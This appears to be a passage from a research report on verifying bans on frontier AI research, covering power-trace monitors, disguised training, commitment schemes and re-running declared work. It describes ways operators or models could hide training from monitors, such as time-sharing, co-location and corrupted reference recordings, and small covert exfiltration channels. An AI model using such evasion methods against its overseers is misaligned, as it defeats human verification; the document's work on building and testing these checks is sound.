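Agents also make the verifier's job easier. Human researchers may decide over lunch what question an experiment should answer, but an agent has to receive that question as text. The prompt then contains the question, the field that left no trace in the table above, word for word, and the agent's output contains its plan and interpretation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists monitoring inference content among 28 possible ways to verify a ban on certain AI research. Automatic classifiers would check prompts, tool use and outputs for forbidden work. Scher sees two obstacles. Users or models may disguise the work, as they already do to get past other classifiers. And because inference needs relatively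 few chips, the method gives high confidence only if it covers almost every relevant cluster. It also requires access to the messages themselves, so it avoids the semantic gap but does not help a verifier who has only hardware observations.

### Signs of experimentation in many jobs

A single run gives little evidence of its purpose, but research produces a characteristic mix of jobs. The most detailed published evidence comes from Acme, a data center of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyzes records from March to August 2023 for two Acme clusters, which have 4,704 A100 GPUs in total and are dedicated to developing language models. The records predate current kinds of research agents, but later work still relies on them. *LM-SimBench* (2026) cites the Acme and Alibaba traces as its examples of operational records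 from GPU clusters.

The median job at Acme lasted two minutes. In Kalos, the newer cluster, pre-training made up 3.2 percent of the jobs and used 94.0 percent of the GPU time, while evaluations made up 92.9 percent of the jobs and used 0.8 percent of the time. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in the six months, so it ran roughly a hundred evaluations a day. An operator that only served customers would have no reason to run thousands of such short jobs, so the mixture is good evidence that somebody was developing models.

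The evaluations also had a recognizable pattern of GPU use. One that tested programming ability spent 29.5 percent of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19.0 percent running the programs that the model had written, so the GPU computed for only about half the job. A chat service loads its model once and then keeps the GPU busy. A counter could therefore probably distinguish an evaluation from a chat service, while the phases of inference alone would not be enough to do so.

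Timing is a further clue, because the importance people attached to a job affected when it ran. Acme reserved most of its capacity for pre-training and fitted evaluations into what was left, so evaluations waited longest in the queue although they were the smallest jobs. The chain from goal to program to trace leaves out this kind of influence.

These findings are awkward for a verifier, however, because the categories relied partly on the operator's records, including each job's working directory and the messages its program printed. The hardware readings were 15 seconds apart, so a median job had about eight of them. Even with all these records, some jobs remained unclassified. About 40 percent of jobs failed, and a job restarted after a failure can look like a deliberate repeat.

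#### Sweeps and grids

A *sweep* is a series of runs that vary one or more settings over a list of values, and it may be the clearest sign of an experiment. If a researcher doubles the batch size from run to run, each run's steps take longer than the last's, and an observer could recognize the series and identify the setting from that pattern. The observer could also suspect an experiment, since there is little reason to make several versions of a product that differ only in batch size, but wouldn't know what the researcher hoped to learn.

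Large grids of runs are harder to interpret than this suggests. The main experiment in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) had 2,160 training runs: 48 configurations for each of nine tasks, each run with five random seeds. An observer who counted all the runs would still have to work out how they were organized, and the five seeds would give nearly identical traces. Several runs also shared each GPU. The paper's estimate of 260 to 415 GPU hours assumes 16 at a time, so a power reading from one GPU would show the combined draw of 16 runs.

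Job boundaries also do not always match the boundaries between trials or training runs. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes two arrangements for research by AI agents. For two of its tasks, each trial got a fresh worker with eight H100s, so every trial would appear as a separate job. For the third, 97 trials ran one after another in a single long-lived worker. Each trial used ten seeds, at about 26 seconds per seed, so that one job contained about 970 short training runs.

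#### What a set of runs reveals about the question

The tasks of Pakhomov and colleagues allow a closer look, because the researchers wrote the questions and know which runs each answer needed. They used simulated GPUs, which replay recorded runs at their original pace and return the original results. (These GPUs report themselves to monitoring tools as H100s, which says something about how easily software can supply such readings.)

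In one task, an agent had to choose which of nine optimizers to adopt for training a language model. A candidate could take at most 25 percent longer than the current optimizer and had to reach a lower error by a certain step. The agent could start up to 50 training runs, five for each of the nine candidates and five for the current optimizer. Within half an hour, it was clear that eight candidates could not pass, so a careful engineer would have stopped them and finished in 4.0 hours. Claude Opus 5.5, working without help, completed all 50 runs in 19.0 hours, with the GPUs busy 93 percent of the time.

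Either schedule can be used to answer the same question, but the short one reveals more to an observer. In the short schedule, eight candidates stop early and one continues, so an observer could identify the successful candidate without seeing a score. In the long schedule, the run lengths would help only an observer who already knew about the 25 percent rule.

Different questions can also lead to the same runs. Two of the tasks share a set of 40 evaluations of eight ways to handle a model's cached context. One task is to make a table of all the results. The other is to find which methods score within two points of the uncompressed model, for which 19 evaluations are enough. An agent that runs all 40 for both tasks leaves the same kind of trace each time.

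Eight models working without help spent 52 percent of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22 percent on unneeded work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26 percent. Pakhomov and colleagues selected tasks on which agents waste time, so these shares don't describe AI research in general, but they show that a verifier can't assume every run in an experiment contributes to the experiment's purpose.

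### A chip that engineers understand completely

More complete readings would not necessarily reveal a run's purpose. Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a well-known experiment relevant to this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and of an early Atari game console. Engineers know how the chip works at every level, so the researchers could check whether the methods' findings were correct. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and every wire, about 1.5 GB of data a second, while the chip started up three video games.

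"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first removed a chip's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games the chip ran, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. A few transistors were necessary for only one game, but they perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, and have no special connection with any game. It would therefore be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

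The other methods produced similar results. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms much like a brain's, but these were side effects of the computation. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct but explained very little about how the chip processes information. The researchers already had all the data, so more would not have helped.

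The study divided neuroscientists. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience at an early presentation said they had thought of the same idea years before, and others accused the researchers of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain responds differently to the same situation at different times, has spare circuits that take over from damaged ones, and changes its connections as it learns. A microprocessor's software is separate from its hardware, and the same chip can run any number of programs.

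This argument has some force as a defense of brain research, but it supports the comparison between the 6502 and an AI data center. On these points the 6502 resembles a GPU more than a brain, because a GPU is also a designed chip that runs any number of programs.

A more relevant objection here is that the test was narrow. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of each game, and they acknowledge that a task with a single repeated operation could have made the removal experiments more meaningful. A verifier with reference recordings can arrange such tasks. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, prefers trained neural networks as test objects, partly because they share basic properties with brains and partly because nobody knows in advance how they work. Researchers who know the answer may credit a method with finding it when their own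 knowledge led them there. This can also happen when researchers classify GPU recordings they made themselves. Lindsay would judge a method by whether its findings correctly predict the results of new experiments.

*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge with more success, working out the structure of a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks the direction of a fruit fly's head. But the analysis started with a good idea of what the circuit is for, which guided the search for connection strengths that would make it work that way.

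The largest difference is that Jonas and Kording wanted to know how the chip computes, while a verifier mostly wants to know which of several jobs a chip is doing. Jonas and Kording's recordings contained a rhythm specific to each game, so a classifier could probably have identified the game without understanding the chip. This is consistent with the good results for telling training from inference. The study therefore gives no reason to doubt that classifiers can recognize known kinds of work, but it does count against the hope that complete enough readings will let a verifier understand an unfamiliar experiment. Even someone who understood the 6502 perfectly could not learn from it why the player had chosen Donkey Kong.

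### What proposed rules require a verifier to know

How much this matters depends on how the rules are worded. A rule against training above a certain size applies regardless of the purpose of the training, but a rule against research that leads toward a certain kind of AI may depend almost entirely on purpose.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement that contains both kinds. Parshall used the draft's limits for power monitoring. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

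| Provision of the draft | What the verifier must establish | Can hardware readings supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s only in declared facilities | Number and type of chips | The rule does not depend on the work |
| No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Kind and amount of work | Largely, for big runs |
| No further training of existing models above 10²³ operations | Also the model's history | Only with help from records or a tap |
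| Above 10²² operations, only approved techniques | Training code | Rarely |
| Possible exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other safe uses | What the work is for | No |
| No prohibited research toward superintelligence | Content and likely effect of the work | No |

To apply the draft's limits on the amount of computation, a verifier has to know the number format, because the draft counts operations either in total or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An operator could also stop a run, save the weights and continue a month later in another building. To add the two parts together, the verifier has to know that both trained the same model.

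Still, the draft has a clever way to avoid the need to prove purpose in some cases. Under its definitions, unauthorized development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so the verifier has to prove only the kind and amount of work. Another article similarly reverses the burden of proof. If the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the operator must switch them off.

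Baker and colleagues avoid the question of purpose differently, by considering rules on models, data and code. One such rule would require a company to test a new frontier model for its usefulness in building weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. To check this rule, a verifier has to identify the model and run the tests on it, but doesn't need to know why the company trained it.

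Neither approach covers small-scale research. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s make up one server like the one in the opening case, and 10²¹ operations is a tenth of the amount at which the draft requires a company to report a training run. The presumption about purpose therefore does not apply to much of the research that the draft is most intended to prevent.

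For this part, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on people. Their article on verifying the research ban proposes interviewing researchers, checking where they work, and placing auditors inside selected organizations. Scher's later list has the same emphasis, with only five of its 28 mechanisms concerning what declared chips are running. Four of those need the training code, the training data, the content of inference or the identity of the model. The fifth would classify work from signs such as power draw, memory traffic and the user's organization. Scher expects this method to help if a rule simply forbids new training, but not with most realistic definitions of restricted research.

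Even with better readings, it would also be hard to tell which experiments the ban covers. It covers improvements in training methods that "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" but permits research on specific applications. The mathematics experiment might count as work on a tutoring program or as a test of a general way to produce training data. Its scores of 61 and 63 percent would hardly worry anyone. If the solutions from the larger model had raised the score to 90 percent, the same four runs might have revealed a method the ban is meant to cover. A verifier would need the scores to know that, and even the researcher did not have them when the first run began.

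## Checking declared research records against hardware readings

Most of the methods so far try to identify work from its trace. If the operator has already declared the work, the verifier can ask the much narrower question of whether the trace fits the declaration. This turns the inverse problem into a forward one, because the verifier can calculate or record the trace the declared work should produce and compare it with the readings, without listing every other job that might be running. If an agreement requires operators to declare all their work, the verifier also doesn't have to recognize disguised training as training, since any readings that don't fit the declarations need an explanation.

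A clear mismatch between a declaration and the hardware readings means that the declaration is false or incomplete, unless the instrument is at fault. A match is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the declared work could have produced the readings, and other jobs might have produced them too.

### A monitor that has never seen training

Kimpson tested this kind of comparison on one H200. Earlier studies had fitted classifiers to labeled examples of training and other work. Kimpson's *signature check* uses only recordings of permitted work and flags anything that doesn't resemble them. The idea comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart. Kimpson found no earlier experiment that used this approach with a sensor outside the chip.

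The GPU ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current across 62 runs. The runs included the declared work (decode, prefill and idle time), undisguised training, non-AI programs, and training disguised in five ways. *Time-sharing* alternated training with declared inference, while *co-location* ran both at once as separate programs, with the chip's driver dividing the time between them. The other disguises included irregular step timing and a lower power limit.

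Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 numbers, none of which depended on signal strength. An *isolation forest* then scored how unusual each window was. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a window from the rest, with unusual windows taking fewer. Kimpson fitted the forest to decode, prefill and idle time, then set a threshold that 5 percent of the windows from separate decode and idle recordings exceeded.

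The check flagged every window of co-located training and at least 99.9 percent of the windows for each of the other disguises. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle ones.

For continuous monitoring, Kimpson started a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were flagged. The test day contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden by time-sharing, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds after the first training step. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detections if no more than a fifth of the training-free windows in that recording were flagged, but left them out of the median delay.

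The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during the 28 minutes of decode, but that test was so short that the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. The test day had no prefill. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 GPUs, so a large site would need a stricter rule. That seems feasible, since the monitor still found all 188 episodes when it required five flags in a row.

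A classifier that Kimpson fitted to labeled training on the same GPU also found all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during decode. Two classifiers that Kimpson fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's published data were less dependable. One labeled all the declared prefill as training, and the other missed one of the co-located runs completely. This is a reason to record the permitted work on the chip that the verifier will later monitor.

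The study, however, covers only one GPU and one small model, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. It also leaves out the diluted form of low-rank adaptation that caused the most trouble for earlier classifiers. Kimpson did not measure how the set of reference recordings would have to grow for a real service, which might run dozens of models under changing loads.

### When the reference recording is wrong

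The reference recordings come from the operator's own chips, running software the operator controls, so the check has a version of the strong semantic gap. Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can spoil the check.

In a *loud failure*, the monitor raises alarms on declared work. If inspectors forget to record some permitted activity, the monitor flags that activity as foreign. With a reference that contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time, which made it useless but also made the problem obvious.

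In a *silent failure*, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. This can happen if the operator trains a model while the inspectors are recording, because the monitor then accepts training as normal. It can also happen by mistake. In one test, the recordings used to set the threshold contained idle time, but those used to fit the forest did not. The forest therefore gave idle time high scores, which raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised as few alarms on declared work as a good monitor would.

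A verifier can test for silent failure by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it, a test called a *positive control*. The blinded monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of undisguised training, so one control would have exposed the failure. With another kind of corruption, the monitor still caught undisguised training but missed a co-located run. The control must therefore resemble the declared work as closely as a careful operator's hidden work would.

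The inspectors also need to record over several days. A reference made from about four minutes of one decode run flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days, compared with 11 percent of those from the rest of the same run. And the inspectors need some assurance that the operator isn't training during the recordings. Kimpson compares this with the inspection of nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

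### An alarm without a trained model

Kimpson's undisguised training included a control run that carried out every training step and then discarded the update. The run left the weights unchanged, so it could not have improved a model. The signature check flagged every window of it, as it did for real training.

An alarm shows that undeclared work is running, but not whether that work is training a model. Undeclared non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Their scores fell in the same range as those of hidden and undisguised training, so a higher score does not indicate that training is more likely. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent cause.

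To find out whether a model changed, the investigators would have to compare its weights before and after, which means examining the operator's files and not just the current in a cable.

### A worked consistency check

A training record usually contains enough numbers to predict some of the readings. Suppose an operator declares that eight H200s trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this needs

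6 × 7 billion × 20 billion = 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations

Each H200 can do 989 trillion operations a second in the usual format. At 40 percent efficiency, eight of them do 3.16 × 10¹⁵ a second, so the run should take about 265,000 seconds, or 74 hours. That efficiency is realistic for ordinary software. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) measured 40.5 percent for standard PyTorch on eight H100s, which have the same arithmetic speed.

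If the meter shows eight busy chips for 20 hours, the record is wrong. If it shows 74 hours with the rhythm of training, the record has passed, but so would several others:

| Parameters | Tokens | Efficiency | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 40 percent | 74 hours |
| 14 billion | 10 billion | 40 percent | 74 hours |
| 3.5 billion | 40 billion | 40 percent | 74 hours |
| 7 billion | 25 billion | 50 percent | 74 hours |

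A more detailed record allows more tests. If it gives a batch size of 500,000 tokens, the run has 40,000 steps of 6.6 seconds, and a current probe should detect a dip at the end of each step, during the optimizer update. The length of the dip depends on the number of parameters, not the number of tokens. At 28 bytes per parameter, the update moves 196 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. If the program splits this evenly over the eight chips, each needs at least 5 milliseconds at full memory speed, while a 14-billion-parameter model would need at least 10. A probe might therefore distinguish the first two rows of the table, although none of the experiments described here tried it.

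Efficiency is the weak point, because an operator who declares 40 percent but achieves 50 percent finishes in 59 hours and has 15 hours left for something else. The verifier could narrow this margin by timing a few steps of the declared program on similar hardware. Re-running declared work also tightens the limit from a power meter, which Kimpson and colleagues reduced to 0.059 of a chip's capacity in their best case.

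A matching trace supports the declared size and duration of a run. It doesn't show what data the run used or what its purpose was, for the same reason that the runs to increase and to reduce refusals looked alike. Processing 20 billion tokens of school textbooks takes as long as processing 20 billion tokens of code for breaking into computers.

### Committing to the contents

Content has to come from the operator's files, and *hashes* can stop the operator from changing those files later. A hash is a short number that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one character changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same one. The operator can hand over a hash today, keep the file secret, and open it next year. The verifier then recomputes the hash to confirm that the file is the same. This is a *commitment*. (For a short entry,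 the operator has to add a long random number before hashing. Otherwise the verifier could uncover a score of 61 percent by hashing every percentage from 0 to 100.)

For the 74-hour run, the operator could commit to the starting weights, the code, the order of the training data and the weights at regular intervals. The operator could not later change these claims or when they were made, but the commitments would not show that the claims are true. Baker and colleagues name two properties that a verifier has to test in a declaration. *Faithfulness* means that running the declared work produces the claimed results. *Uniqueness* means that nobody could feasibly write a faithful declaration without having run the declared work.

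The direct test of a record's faithfulness is to rerun part of the work. In the scheme of *SciCheck* (2026), a researcher divides a run into segments and commits to each segment's data and its starting and ending weights. A random draw then decides which segments another researcher will repeat, so the first researcher can't prepare only those.

Applied to the declared run, segments of 100 steps would take 11 minutes each, and there would be 400 of them. If a share p of the segments is false and the verifier repeats n at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

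1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tenth of a record's 400 segments are false, rerunning 22 segments chosen at random gives a 90 percent chance of catching at least one false segment. The reruns take four hours on eight H200s, or 5.5 percent of the original computation. If only one segment is false, the chance of catching it is 5.5 percent. Sampling can therefore limit how much of a record is false, but it is unlikely to find a single short experiment that somebody left out or disguised.

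#### Connecting the record with the chips

Re-running a declared job shows that the recipe leads to the result, but not which chips did the original work or what else they did. An operator could run the job on another machine and use the declared machine for something else.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early method for checking training records against hardware readings. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the weights held in its memory and store a hash of the copy where the operator can't alter it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator for a *training transcript* (the data, settings and intermediate weights) that reproduces the stored hash. The weights on one chip contain millions of numbers, so a false transcript is very unlikely to reproduce them by accident.

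The method works best for huge runs. Shavit calculated that a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations among 100,000 chips would take about 60 inspections a year, while a run the size of GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, would take 24,300. The 74-hour run was smaller still, as GPT-3 took over 350 times as much computation.

Two proposals from 2026 collect evidence from the network instead of the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device at the border of a data center that would hash the contents of all traffic in and out and send the verifier only the hashes. The operator would keep the traffic itself and have to produce any part that the verifier later asks for. Each side could use optical splitters to observe what the other side's equipment sends. These splitters divide the light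 in a fiber and contain no processor to tamper with. Nobody has built the complete device yet.

A tap at the site's border doesn't detect work that stays inside. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the operator from taking out the results of undeclared work, focusing on large results such as a model's weights. Research findings can be very small, and the two scores from the mathematics experiment, 61 and 63, fit into 14 bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that connections broken off by apparent hardware faults could carry about a thousand bits a day out of a site with 200,000 GPUs.

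*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a full procedure based on such taps. The taps sit closer to the chips, around groups of a few hundred, and the operator provides a *manifest* stating what each stretch of hashed traffic was. The verifier picks stretches at random. Computers in a sealed room at the operator's site then compare the traffic with its hashes, repeat the computation and test whether it obeyed the rules.

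The meaning of a failed challenge depends on how it fails. If the operator can't produce data that match the hash, the operator has failed outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the manifest may be false or the equipment faulty, so the mismatch needs investigating. The computers in the room belong to different parties, and if their results differ, they release nothing and the difference also needs investigating. Training is harder to cover than serving because its traffic between chips is so heavy. Cankaya suggests either extending the perimeter around the whole training cluster or using taps that record random samples.

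### Results that do not repeat exactly

An honest operator can also fail to reproduce a result, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions can change the total. In the 16-bit format FP16, adding 0.003 to 8 twice gives 8, but adding the two 0.003s first gives 0.006, which is enough to raise the total. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the chip, the software or the timing.

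These differences grow during training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes short test runs with the same starting model and random seed, whose measured errors matched for two steps and differed from the third step on. A check that compares hashes of the final weights would therefore fail honest operators too.

One remedy is to accept small differences. *SciCheck* measures the distance between the repeated segment's final weights and the committed weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Short segments help because each repeat starts from the committed weights, so differences have little time to grow. But any tolerance leaves room for cheating. Donaghy and colleagues argue that approximate methods could miss a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a few training examples can add to a model.

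Their own solution fixes the order of every addition. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that anyone can repeat any step on different hardware and get the same bits. They publish a hash for every step and suggest that many volunteers check a few steps each. Training took about five times as much GPU time as with optimized PyTorch. On a single eight-GPU server, the efficiency was 5.9 percent. At that efficiency, the declared 74-hour run would take three weeks.

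Another approach leaves the operator's software unchanged and reproduces its rounding afterward. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, reproduce a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, does this for inference. Its emulator adds numbers in the same order as each GPU kernel and uses a 4 GB table of the chip's exact answers for one function. The operator has to log the chip model, the weights, the software versions, the division of work among chips and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the log needs one whole number per step. This seems the more practical route for inference, although the emulator is a slow prototype and was demonstrated on a model with 4 billion parameters.

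### Which fields each method can test

The research record for the mathematics experiment had nine fields. Scher and Thiergart expect that re-running parts of a training run can verify almost every property of the run, but a run is only part of an experiment.

| Field | Hardware readings | Re-running committed files | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | No | No; a hash can show that the text existed before the run | Needed |
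| Starting model | Size at most | Yes | Needed for its origin, if earlier records are missing |
| Data | Amount | Yes, for the contents | Needed for authorship by people |
| Code and settings | Number and length of steps | Yes | Needed for the reasons behind them |
| Runs | Yes: chips, start and end | Expected duration only | Useful for runs elsewhere |
| Comparison | Two tests of the same shape | Yes, for the calculation | Needed for whether it was the planned one |
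| Result | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Interpretation | No | Partly | Needed |
| Responsibility | No | No; a digital signature identifies a key | Needed |

Hardware readings are most useful for checking the field that lists the runs, because they can expose an omission. A researcher might train five models and report only the best two, in a record whose files are all genuine. Re-running the two reported trainings would confirm that record, but a meter or counter showing three further periods of training would contradict it.

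The two solution sets in the data field need different checks. If the company kept the larger model and the prompts, a verifier could have the model write some of solution set B again and compare the text. Human writing can't be reproduced this way, so evidence that people wrote set A would have to come from contracts, drafts or interviews.

A verifier can partly test the interpretation. With 1,000 problems, chance alone moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points, so the scores support the researcher's note that a gap of two points may mean nothing, but they don't show whether the company believed it. For purpose in general, Cankaya distinguishes the mechanical task of checking that a model is on an approved list from the judgment needed to decide whether its outputs are evidence of a forbidden use. The draft would let AI inspectors make some of these judgments, but how well they would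 resist deliberate deception is an open question.

### Secrecy and cost

Companies keep their training data, methods and weights secret, especially from rival states. Shavit lists this first among the reasons a verifier can't simply repeat a whole training run, ahead of the cost and the fact that a repeat wouldn't reproduce the results exactly. Hashes keep the files secret until the verifier challenges a record, but then someone's computer has to process the files themselves.

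Cankaya's sealed room is meant to solve this with at least three computers, including one trusted by each of the operator, the verifier and a third party. The computers receive the same inputs and release a short verdict only if their results match. Even a mismatch can leak one bit, since someone could rig a computer to cause it, so the parties would have to agree on a limit for such faults.

A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid the shared room because it shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the secret inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs that cover a single property and take less computation. For example, an operator could prove that a committed model reaches a claimed score on questions the auditor chose. This would cover the result field without exposing the model, and the computation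 required doesn't depend on the length of the training. Proofs of whole computations are still very slow to generate. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself would take less than half a second at 40 percent efficiency.

The overhead of ordinary commitments depends on how often the operator makes them. The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data at every update, chains the records together with signatures, and replays about 1 percent of the updates. Training took at most 19 percent longer for models of up to 2 billion parameters on two GPUs. A verifier can also use the chain to check whether the run used a particular text, or to establish that it didn't.

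Liu and Sharma's tests caught nearly all alterations large enough to matter, but they spread the altered data evenly over the run. If a trainer altered only ten updates, replaying 1 percent of the run's updates would include an altered one only about one time in ten. The practical version also relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge that program. That may be enough for a public leaderboard of research results, the main use they have in mind, but probably not against a state.

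Storage also adds to the cost. To be able to restart the 7-billion-parameter run from any of its 400 segments, the operator would need to store the weights and the optimizer's state for each one, which takes about 84 GB per segment and 34 TB in all. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by letting the researcher delete the segments that the draw didn't select. Cankaya expects the checks to be politically acceptable only if their total cost is below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

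### Research that nobody can declare in advance

A chat service does roughly the same thing every day, so its operator can describe it beforehand. In research, the next experiment depends on the last result, so an operator can't provide reference recordings of experiments that nobody has thought of yet.

Kimpson cites a known problem in computer security, that unusual behavior is hard to detect when permitted behavior is open-ended. An agreement can avoid this by requiring operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload counts as an anomaly. For research, that would mean either constant alarms or a declaration as broad as "training experiments", which would also cover hidden training.

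Commitments suit research better because the operator can make them as the work happens. A researcher could commit to the question, code and data a minute before starting a run, and to the result a minute after it ends. The manifest in Cankaya's draft doesn't need a plan, since the operator writes it from traffic that the taps have already hashed. The drawback is that detection can take longer. A signature check can raise an alarm within seconds, while a random challenge may not check a forbidden experiment until months later, when the researchers already know the answer.

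Paperwork is also most burdensome for small experiments relative to their size, since documenting a forty-minute run may take longer than the run itself. For this reason, Shavit would like to exempt some chips used for education and small-scale research. An eight-GPU server like the one in the opening case might well qualify, even if it ran forbidden experiments.
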